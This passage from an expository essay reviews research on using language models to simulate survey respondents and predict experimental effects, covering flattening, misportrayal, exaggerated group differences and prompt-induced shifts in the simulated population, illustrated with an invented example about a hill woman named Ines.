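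Several errors can produce a miss like this. Extending the invented example shows how four of them differ. Suppose Ines's family belongs to a minority from the hills above the town. In a survey, 100 hill women and 100 other women say how many days a week they would like to work for pay. Of the hill women, 40 say none, 20 say two and 40 say four, an average of two days. The other women average three.

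- *A wrong group average.* The simulated hill women average one day and the other simulated women average two. The difference between the groups is right, but both levels are too low.
- *Flattening*, or simulating a group's members as more alike than they are. All 100 simulated hill women say two days. The average is exactly right, but 80 of the 100 real women gave a different answer.
- *Exaggerated differences between groups.* The simulated hill women average one day and the others average four. The average for all 200 women is still 2.5, so the total looks fine.
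- *Misportrayal*, or portraying a group as outsiders see it. When an interviewer asks why they don't want more work, 60 hill women mention the bus and 10 mention tradition. When the other women answer as they imagine a hill woman would, 20 mention the bus and 60 mention tradition. Among the simulated hill women, the numbers are 25 and 55. The model could get every figure about working days right and still give the neighbours' account of the hill women.

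### Wrong averages and exaggerated differences

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models with 60 American groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's surveys. It scored the similarity of their answers from 0 to 1, based on how far answers must move along a scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the model always answers "a fair amount", the answers must move one step out of a possible three, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

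When the prompt named no group, the models' answers on most topics differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, Mormons and widowed people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually moved its answers towards that group's, but only modestly, and the same groups remained badly represented.

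In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) note that ChatGPT's answers in early tests matched national averages but not the links between people's characteristics and their opinions. As their title suggests, a model might infer an opinion from everything in a profile, remember published survey results or apply a stereotype. They gave more than two dozen models the profiles of people who had answered 30 policy questions in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. They then fitted the same regression to the real and simulated answers to compare how strongly each characteristic predicted people's opinions.

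The models relied heavily on party for every issue, but there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. This suggests stereotyping, although memory may also have helped, because the researchers chose a survey year that the models' training text probably covered. Shor and colleagues also placed all the real and simulated people on a single left-right scale. Of 27 models, 26 put Democrats and Republicans too far apart, by 22% to 324%. Pew's digital twins likewise exaggerated differences between groups.

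Shor and colleagues conclude that models do much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, are less clear:

| Group | Real respondents | Average error per policy | Policies where the model had the majority on the right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 points | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
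| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, even though the survey included 34 times as many White Republicans. The error depended more on a group's party than on how rare the group was. But the model predicted the majority position among Black Republicans correctly on only half the policies, which is no better than chance.

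*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether models could predict each Singaporean subgroup's most common answer to 214 World Values Survey questions. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. Seven smaller models averaged 45.0% overall, but 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44 and 48.9% for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24. The models generally did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for older, Malay and Indian ones.

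### When naming the group doesn't help

Researchers condition a model on a group by naming the group in the prompt, because they expect the answers to fit that group better. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested this by comparing conditioned answers with a method that ignores the group. The survey question listed 13 life events, such as a visit to an emergency room, and respondents ticked those that applied. Doudkin calculated the real percentages for three narrow groups, each defined by gender, age band, region and education. Nobody had published these figures, so the models could not have memorised them.

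Using the national percentages as estimates for all three groups gave an average error of 7.00 points. Simulating the groups gave a larger average error, 7.65 points, even when Doudkin counted only the better of two ways of asking the model. The simulation was more accurate in three of the six comparisons and less accurate in the other three. A test against national figures cannot detect this failure, because a model that ignores the group will still give the right national answer.

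Doudkin then looked at 30 more groups and found that the models' estimates did contain some information about them. The average errors were 6.08 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.09 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, both still worse than the 4.85 from using the national percentages. But both models' estimates were fairly accurate about which groups were above or below average on each event, with typical correlations of 0.79 and 0.86. Doudkin had picked groups that differed widely, which makes high correlations easier to get.

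Suppose the real figures for three groups are 15%, 20% and 25%, and the model gives 25%, 30% and 35%. The model gets the order and the gaps right but overestimates every group by 10 points. Someone who answers 20% for all three groups misses by only 5, 0 and 5 points. If the model's estimates are off by a similar amount for every group, researchers can use real answers from a few groups to correct the rest. Real answers from one group cut Gemini's average error to 3.52 points. Doudkin's company has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, but the main result counts against the way such companies usually validate them.

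### Comparing simulated people with insiders and outsiders

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) measured misportrayal directly. They recruited 3,200 Americans across 16 identities, including Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023 answered the same questions "from the perspective of" someone with each identity. People and models all answered in free text, because multiple-choice answers would have hidden differences in how people explained themselves.

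Wang and colleagues then checked whether the simulated answers were closer to the insiders' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures, based on shared words, similarity of meaning and ratings of what each answer conveyed. One question asked what it is like to be a person with a given identity in America. For this question, applying the six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The six measures overlap, so the 24 comparisons are not independent tests.

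Two political questions gave 48 comparisons for each group. Simulated answers were closer to the imitations in 32 of the 48 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 15 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration policy as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

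Flattening, where simulated answers vary less than human ones, was more widespread and occurred for nearly every model, identity and measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns. In contrast, one real participant described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary.

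Newer models have the same problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 14 facts about each of 2,012 Singaporeans and simulated every person 30 times. Real respondents' agreement that immigrants fill important jobs averaged 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. The simulated average was 2.00, so almost every simulated person agreed. When rating whether benefit fraud is justifiable on a scale from 1 to 10, real respondents averaged 2.51 and simulated respondents averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score. Answers this uniform erase differences both between Malay, Indian and Chinese Singaporeans and within each group. The same technique can therefore exaggerate group differences on a question about party politics and remove them on a question about fraud.

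### Three proposed causes

One explanation for the larger errors is that some groups write little of the text that models learn from. The results for Malays and Indians in Singapore fit this explanation, but other results don't. People write a great deal about Republicans, yet every model whose results Shor and colleagues broke down by party had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. Regional training also gave mixed results. Of the small models Tan and colleagues tested, one built for Southeast Asia was the most accurate before further training, and another built for the region was the least accurate.

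Wang and colleagues attribute the problem more specifically to who wrote the text. Writers seldom state their identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who can see. This would explain the result for White people, since others mention their race more often than they do. It also suggests prompting with names, which appear next to a writer's own text more often than group labels do. Using typically Black names often brought answers closer to those of real Black Americans, with exceptions such as Black men simulated by Llama 2, but names helped less for White Americans.

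Another proposed cause is training that favours safe answers. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's davinci, which did not have this extra training, matched very conservative and very liberal Americans almost equally well (scores of 0.772 and 0.768). The later text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, matched both groups less well but was closer to the liberals (0.661 and 0.711). It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Some models in Singapore also refused to answer questions on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, although never more than 6.66% of the time.

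Caution about offensive subjects cannot be the whole explanation. One of Wang and colleagues' models was an "uncensored" one, whose developers had removed moralising replies from its training examples, and it flattened groups too. Wang and colleagues blame the basic training objective, which rewards a model for predicting likely text. But that objective alone should preserve variety. If 60% of texts continue one way and 40% another, and the model gives the first continuation a probability of p, its average loss is

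−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 0.6. A model that learned this perfectly would produce both continuations in the right proportions. All four of their models had been through further training on example replies or human feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much of the flattening came from that stage.

The remaining explanation applies even to a model with no prejudice. A group label is weak evidence about an individual. Suppose 60% of women who fit a description would refuse a job. A model that is given only the description and always picks the most likely answer will answer no for all of them. This is the best possible guess about each woman, but it raises the estimated share of refusals from 60% to 100%. Doudkin's panels of 500 people contained only 57 to 120 different descriptions, and repeated answers to the same description were nearly identical. With two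 of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents. When Doudkin asked for the probability of each event instead, no event had an average of zero in the national panels.

Sparse descriptions contribute to flattening but don't fully account for it. Lam and colleagues' 14 facts would distinguish most people from one another, yet their simulated Singaporeans were close to unanimous on several questions. Sparse descriptions also don't explain exaggerated party differences, where models treat a party label as more informative than it is.

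### How much of the error is real

Small groups are hard to measure in human surveys too. For a question that splits a group evenly, the margin of error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people surveyed. That is 9 points for the 121 Black Republicans, far too little to explain an average error of 26.9, but 16 points for the 41 Malays aged 35 to 44 in the Singapore survey. With so few people, chance can easily change which of two popular answers is more common in the sample, so even a perfect model of the Malay population would sometimes be scored as wrong.

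Tan and colleagues checked for noise from small samples by testing whether the most common answer had a narrower lead in smaller groups, and found no relationship. But the same lead is much less reliable in a smaller group. A lead of 10 percentage points is about 4 people in a group of 41 and about 31 people in a group of 307. Some of the gap between Malay and Chinese Singaporeans may therefore still be noise.

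*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found little sign of group bias in Chile. The study simulated 1,482 people from a national survey and compared GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 16 questions by sex, age and urban or rural area. Accuracy was no lower for women or rural residents, and it was about 3 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest group. The study did not test education or social class, where one might expect larger gaps.

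A model can also be equally accurate for different groups without having learned anything about them, if it gives everyone the most common answer and the groups happen to agree. On trust in political parties, three different models each matched exactly 94.0% of answers, and their other scores are what one would get by giving everyone the most common answer.

Better prompts and more data sometimes help. In one of Doudkin's tests, expanding four facts into a written profile reduced the error, although this added no new information about anyone. Tan and colleagues trained their small models on the survey's results for 50 groups and tested them on 48 new combinations, such as age with ethnicity. Average accuracy rose by 17.4 points, but the new combinations were made up of the same 2,012 respondents, so the training data already reflected their answers. The benefits were also uneven. Accuracy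 for Malays aged 55 to 64 rose from 39.7% to 55.2%, which was still the lowest of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity. When Tan and colleagues measured how far off the answers were, instead of counting exact matches, the relative gap between the best and worst groups grew from 28% to 34%.

An apparent improvement from a new prompt may also be a chance effect of the order in which it lists facts. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about the same 200 people in 100 different orders. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

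### Groups whose options have been limited

These errors matter more for counterfactual preferences because people most often suspect adaptive preferences in groups that have had few options, such as poor women and people with disabilities. Outsiders often have firm views about what these groups would want. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers may press for medical treatment while autistic people ask for accommodations and less stigma. A model that has learned mainly from relatives would give the relatives' answer when simulating an autistic person.

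For Ines's group, misportrayal would distort what an option-set test is meant to estimate. Of the 100 real hill women, 60 said the bus kept them from wanting more work. Suppose a workshop within walking distance would lead each of those 60 to want one more day of work a week and would change nobody else's answer. The average would rise by 0.6 days. Only 25 of the simulated women mentioned the bus, so the same calculation would give 0.25 days, and a planner might build the workshop somewhere else. A model that reproduced a different theory, that hill women secretly long to escape tradition, could overestimate the rise instead.

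Flattening would also mislead the planner if the workshop offered only four-day jobs. 40 real hill women already want four days, but everyone in the flattened sample wants two, so the jobs would seem to suit nobody.

An error in the model's average answer for a group cancels out of the estimated change only if it is the same in both towns. This is especially uncertain when the group's members have rarely lived anywhere like the altered town. More writing by hill women would help a model describe their reasons, but most of it would be about their current lives.

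## Predicting the effects of randomised experiments

Surveys of towns with and without a workshop can't settle whether a model's error stays the same when conditions change, because employers choose where to open. A randomised experiment can, because it leaves that choice to chance. Suppose a government draws 20 towns by lottery from a list of 40 and opens a workshop in each. If A is 1 in the towns it draws and 0 in the others, then, apart from chance variation,

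E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Interviewers can measure the left side, the difference between the average answers in the two groups of towns. The right side is the average treatment effect, and the two are equal because a lottery assigns the towns regardless of what women want. If the real change were 30 points, as in the earlier example, a model that predicted 47 would be wrong by 17.

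Even this experiment can't measure Ines's own change, but a simulation will give a figure for it. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulates answers to an inflation survey, says one of the method's biggest advantages is that the same simulated person can answer in every condition. Subtracting one answer from another gives an effect for each person, but researchers have no real individual effect to compare it with and can only check the average.

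### Seventy American survey experiments

The best results so far come from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning the original researchers had recorded their plans in advance. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone then answers the same questions. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experimental materials and a profile of an imaginary participant, collected its answers, and estimated each treatment effect by comparing average answers across conditions. Across 476 treatment effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

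GPT-4's training text might have described some of these experiments. The July 2026 *Nature* version of Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It separately scores the studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation remained high for those studies, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing results from its training text. It could still have drawn on similar published experiments, which are common for a new vaccine message but rare for a new workshop in a town like Ines's.

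A high correlation does not mean that the predictions are the right size. Suppose three leaflets about jobs raise the share of women who want paid work by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. Each prediction is four times the real effect, so the correlation is 1. But the predictions are off by 6 points on average, while predicting no effect for any leaflet would be off by only 2. If a leaflet is worth printing only when it raises the share by at least 5 points, a planner who trusted the model would print two of the leaflets, though none is worth printing.

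Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says the predictions were about twice the real size. If every prediction were exactly double the real effect, its error would be as large as the error from predicting no effect. Such a model would be very good at ranking leaflets, but it would estimate the size of their effects no better than assuming they had none. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, in the German newspaper taz, reports that human forecasters overestimated effects too. Bickley notes that combining human forecasts with GPT-4's was more accurate than using either alone.

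The correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome. The interventions may all have similar effects, and ranking ten similar leaflets, as a planner might need to do, is harder than telling a strong message in one experiment from a weak one in another.

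Other tests also gave better results for simple questions. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked for forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation of the model. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when a workshop matters more in a town that also has a nursery.

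### Classic experiments on digital twins

Even digital twins, which contain so much information about real people, reproduced only about half of the effects that people showed in one set of experiments. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built the public dataset of that name and ran 16 well-known experiments from behavioural economics on about 2,000 Americans and then on their twins. Eleven of the experiments randomly assigned people to different versions of a question. The human participants produced the expected effect in ten of these, and the twins fully reproduced six of the ten. In the other five experiments, every participant answered the same questions, and the twins matched the human result in two.

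Several of the failures happened because the twins all gave much the same answer. In one experiment, people judged a physician's decision to operate more favourably when the operation had succeeded than when it had failed, even though the successful operation was the riskier one. The twins all approved of the decision either way. In another, people were divided between a safe lottery and a risky one, and the way the choice was presented changed how many took each. Every twin took the safe one. In a third, participants first saw a high or a low number, meant to sway their guesses about how many African countries are in the United Nations. This had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them answered correctly that there are 54.

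The sunk-cost experiment tests whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it. Real participants did, but the twins showed the opposite effect. This failure was worse than showing no effect, because someone using the twins to choose a policy would have picked the wrong one.

Even the successes are hard to interpret, because textbooks describe many of these experiments. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new preregistered studies on people from the same group and their twins. Among other things, they tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new one. They also failed to reproduce two effects in which adding another option changes how people choose among the existing ones. Peng and colleagues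 think the twins probably did better on the classic version because the models' training data included descriptions of it.

The twins were also poor guides to individuals. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model knew only each person's demographic details. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 experiments from the same dataset and found that twins can reproduce an average effect while providing little information about who differs from the average. They point out that shuffling the simulated answers among the people in an experiment would not change the average effect, so a test of the average would not detect that the answers were matched to the wrong people. To decide whether to offer Ines a training place, and not just how many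 places to fund, a value learner would need predictions that are accurate for individuals.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often simulate an experiment because they can't run it, so they have no real effect to compare with the simulated one. Instead, they usually check statistical realism, which is how well simulated answers reproduce the observed properties of human answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether simulations that pass this check also estimate effects accurately.

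Li and Ji used an international experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of 11 interventions or a control group. Some participants learned how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, defined as the number of trees (zero to eight) that participants earned by working on a task. Li and Ji rescaled all three outcomes to run from 0 to 100.

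GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then each simulated every participant. Each prompt gave the participant's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, social status, politics and estimate of how many climate scientists agree. It also included the text of any intervention the participant had received. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of simple regression to the same details.

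| Method | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |

The models' errors were 1.07 times as large as the regressions' when predicting answers, but 2.10 times as large when predicting effects. The regressions had the advantage of learning from other people who received the same intervention, whose answers would not be available in a real application. They had this advantage in both tasks, but it made almost no difference when predicting answers.

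Two simulations can have the same average error on individual answers but differ in how accurately they estimate an intervention's effect. Suppose a model's answers are 25 points too high for half the participants in both the intervention and control groups, and 25 points too low for the rest. Individual answers are off by 25 points on average, but the errors cancel, so the estimated effect is exactly right. Now suppose every simulated answer in the intervention group is 9 points higher. Half of the errors in that group grow to 34 points and the other half shrink to 16, so individual answers are still off by 25 points on average, but the estimated effect is 9 points too high.

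Li and Ji also compared countries and found a correlation of only 0.10 between the error in simulated answers and the error in predicted effects. A model's accuracy on a country's answers was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the effects there. (Hewitt and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 instead compared predicted effects with real ones.) For GPT-4o-mini, the ten countries with the most accurate answers and the ten with the most accurate effects had three in common. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 62 countries would typically share one or two.

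Part of this weak relationship may be noise in the human data. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 groups leaves about 80 people per group in each country. If their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured difference between two groups will miss the true effect by about 3 points on average, by chance. That would weaken any correlation across countries and could account for much of the regressions' error. Noise is less likely to explain why the language models' error was twice as large, since both methods were compared with the same measurements.

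### Choosing a prompt by its realism

Noise also can't explain what happened when Li and Ji tried to improve the prompts. To imitate a researcher who has no experimental results yet, they compared several prompts on 5,093 people from the group that received no intervention. They then ran two of the prompts on the full experiment.

One prompt added the answers of six real people with similar demographics, from the same country and the same group in the experiment. For participants who had received an intervention, the examples therefore showed the models how others who had received it answered. This prompt gave the lowest error in individual answers for all three models, but it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Gemini's average error for action rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points, and Claude's rose from 8.4 to 44.2, which is about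 three and a half of the eight trees.

The other prompt told the model to work out the person's environmental values and sense of obligation before answering. This prompt reduced the error in the estimated effects in eight of the nine combinations, to an overall average of 5.4 to 5.8 points, which is not far from the regressions' error. Its results for individual answers were mixed. A researcher who picked the prompt with the most realistic answers would have chosen the first one and made the estimated effects less accurate.

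The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the error for answers, so a researcher who checked only the answers might have concluded that the prompt hardly matters. For effects, the prompt and its interaction with the type of outcome accounted for between 21% and 65% of the variation in the error, depending on the model. Both prompts made answers more realistic mainly in richer and more equal countries with better internet access, but improvements in the estimated effects didn't follow this pattern. Making a simulation more realistic for an underrepresented population therefore doesn't guarantee better estimates of an intervention's effects there.

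The same mismatch may appear in American data. Pew's digital twins were especially bad at reproducing Republicans' opinions, but Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects were somewhat more accurate for Republican samples. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What people believe and what they do

The language models made their largest errors on action. In the human data, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with action, so people who believed in it were only slightly more likely to work for trees. The simulated correlation for GPT-4o-mini was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the six examples and 0.75 with the prompt about values. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly inferred people's actions from their stated beliefs.

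They then rewrote three of the interventions. Reversing the argument about scientific agreement reduced GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.49 points, as one would expect if the model follows the argument. The predictions for action showed no consistent pattern. Telling the model to treat attitudes and actions separately increased the error for action in all three interventions.

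The exaggerated link between belief and action can't be the main cause of the errors, because the prompt about values produced by far the strongest link and also the most accurate estimates of the effects. Li and Ji accept that the link explains only part of the problem. They add that the models did better on interventions about social norms, which people often write about, than on those that asked participants to imagine something personal, such as their own future. A participant who writes a letter to a future generation may be affected by writing it, whereas the model only processes a description of the exercise.

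The gap between attitudes and actions matters for Ines's town because the question "Would you like to have a paid job?" asks about an attitude. Whether a woman turns up at the workshop every morning also depends on who collects the children, whether her husband objects and whether the machines hurt her back. A model that treats wanting a job as nearly the same as taking one could predict the survey answers correctly and still lead a planner to build a workshop that is half empty.

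### Other experiments and newer models

Li and Ji repeated part of the analysis on two other experiments. One tested six ways of preparing people to resist climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about scientific agreement, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries. In both, simulations with more realistic answers again did not reliably estimate effects more accurately, and different factors drove the errors in answers and the errors in effects. All three experiments were about climate change, so they don't show whether the mismatch is as large for work, health or family life.

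Another limitation is that all three models were small, inexpensive versions that were already dated by 2026, and Li and Ji did not train them further on human data. Larger and newer models might estimate the effects much better, since GPT-4 far surpassed GPT-3.5 in Lippert and colleagues' test. A better model may get both the answers and the effects right, but realistic answers still wouldn't guarantee accurate effects, because the arithmetic in the example with 25-point errors applies to any model.

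Tests on newer models are not encouraging so far, although they mostly measure something other than how well the models predict experimental effects. Peng and colleagues built digital twins with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat the older GPT-4.1, whose best correlation with individuals' answers was 0.23. Wang, Hunt and colleagues found that newer models and fuller information about each person improved some aspects of the twins' performance but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needs.

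Training a model on past experiments may work better than waiting for newer models. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers in studies it had never seen. A closer match to that distribution doesn't establish that the model predicts treatment effects more accurately, so this needs a separate check.

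### From leaflets to workshops

Most of these experiments tested something that people can read or do in a few minutes, and the model received the same text as the participants. The results therefore support using a model to decide which messages to test. A planner with ten leaflets for a well-surveyed population could have a model rank them, test the top three on real women, and assume that the predicted effects are too large. An information test on Ines is similar to these experiments if it gives her an accurate account of what the packing plant pays, but less so if it gives her full information about her life, because that is more than any leaflet contains.

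An option-set test is about a real workshop, but the prompt only describes one. Real women would respond to the workshop over months, as neighbours brought home wages and the town got used to seeing women go to work. Field experiments, which researchers run in people's ordinary lives, are closer to this situation. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. But their method was weaker on experiments involving ethnicity and social norms, two of the things most likely to affect what a hill woman says about paid work.

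If a government ran the lottery of 40 towns, it could compare a model's prediction with the real change and learn whether to trust the model in the next region. But a good result would apply only to the version of the option-set test in which a workshop opens next month. Correctly predicting the effects of leaflets, or even workshops, is weak evidence that a model can predict the effect of a different upbringing, which no lottery can assign.

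## Why changing a prompt is not the same as intervening on a person

A lottery that decides which towns get a workshop works because it doesn't change the women who live there. The woman in a prompt, however, consists of whatever the model infers from the text, so when a researcher changes the town, the model may also infer a different woman.

Language models learn to predict text, so they treat every sentence in a prompt as evidence about the rest. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary world in which 75% of conversations are about the weather and 25% are fairy tales. Conversations that open with "It is a sunny day" are equally likely to be either, so a model trained on them will follow that opening with a fairy tale half the time. But if someone forced every conversation to open with that sentence, 75% would still be about the weather, because forcing the opening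 wouldn't change what people wanted to talk about. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a similar error in models that choose actions. A model that treats its own past choices as evidence tends to repeat them, and often settles on the wrong option.

Lin and colleagues use the term "user drift" for cases where the intervention described in the prompt changes who the model is implicitly simulating. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two AI health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model starts answering like a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model plays someone less active. If the simulated men prefer the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be simulating men who are easier to please.

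### The same question put to different people

Lin and colleagues express the problem in two formulas. As before, *A* is the condition, *Y* is a woman's answer and *E* is an average. The other symbols are:

- *a* stands for either value of *A*, so *Y(a)* is the answer she would give in condition *a*.
- *L* is the set of traits that the prompt states, such as her age and number of children.
- *X* is her full set of traits, including those that the prompt leaves out, such as her ambition.
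- *P* is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The integral sign ∫ adds up the results for every possible set of traits.

The average answer that real women with traits L would give in condition a is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | L) dX.

The average answer from a model that predicts what usually goes with the words in its prompt is

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] · P(X | A = a, L) dX.

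Both formulas weight how each type of woman answers in condition a by how common that type is. For real women, the mix of types is P(X | L), which is the same in both towns because their traits were set before the workshop opened. For the model, the mix is P(X | A = a, L), which can differ between towns because the model uses the prompt's information about the workshop when it fills in traits the prompt left out, including traits a woman would have had before the workshop opened.

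Mentioning a job offer in a prompt can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of the women who fit a prompt are ambitious. Ambitious women want paid work with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.3, whether or not anyone offers them a job, so the offer has no effect. But in the model's training text, most women with a job offer had applied for one, so mentioning an offer raises the model's implied share of ambitious women to 80%. The implied share of women who want paid work then rises from 50% to 70%.

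| | Ambitious women | Women who want paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Real women, without an offer | 40% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% |
| Real women, with an offer | 40% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% |
| Simulated women, without an offer | 40% | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50% |
| Simulated women, with an offer | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% |

The simulated rise of 20 percentage points comes entirely from replacing some of the women. Lin and colleagues prove that the true effect equals the simulated effect minus the change in answers caused by the population shift alone, averaged over the two conditions. Here the true effect is 20 − 20 = 0. Drift in the population can also hide a real effect. If the prompt said that the offer came from a programme for the long-term unemployed, the model might simulate a woman who had turned down work for years.

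The 70% figure could be exactly right for women who have job offers in ordinary life. Li and Ji warn that simulated answers can stay realistic while the comparison between conditions is wrong, and this is one way that can happen.

### Demand that rises with the price

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from a study of supermarket prices. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) surveyed about 1,000 Americans on whether they would buy each of 40 products, including cola, dog food and batteries. For each product, each person saw one of 11 prices, chosen at random, ranging from zero to twice the regular price. They then asked GPT-4o-mini about each product at each price 50 times.

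Fewer people bought as prices rose, but the model's demand curve was an inverted U. As the price rose from a low level, simulated customers first became more likely to buy, then less likely. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which would rarely appear in a model's training data.

Gui and Toubia also had the model fill in facts that the prompt didn't state. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible for a real shop but wrong for an experiment, because a researcher who prints a new price on a label doesn't change what the customer paid last month. The guesses could explain the odd curve, since a very cheap carton of milk may be about to go off, and an expensive one seems reasonable if milk has always cost that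 much. But Gui and Toubia did not test whether these particular guesses caused the curve, and the model they used, GPT-4o-mini, was a small one from 2024.

They argue that better models will not remove the problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The product costs $6. Would you buy it?" could mean what customers do when a shop happens to charge $6, or what they would do if an experimenter set the price at $6. In causal notation, with D as the price and Y as the purchase decision, these are P(Y | D) and P(Y | do(D)). If the right answers differ, no model can give both in reply to the same prompt. This doesn't establish which question a given model will answer, and developers could in principle train a model to treat every such prompt as an experiment.

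Blind prompts, which don't mention the experiment, don't always fail badly. GPT-4's predictions for the 70 American survey experiments correlated strongly with the real effects, in a study that Gui and Toubia list as using blind prompts. Drift may matter less when the treatment is a message that researchers could show to anyone. A price, by contrast, gives information about the shop, and a workshop that hires women gives information about the town and its families.

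### Adding more detail

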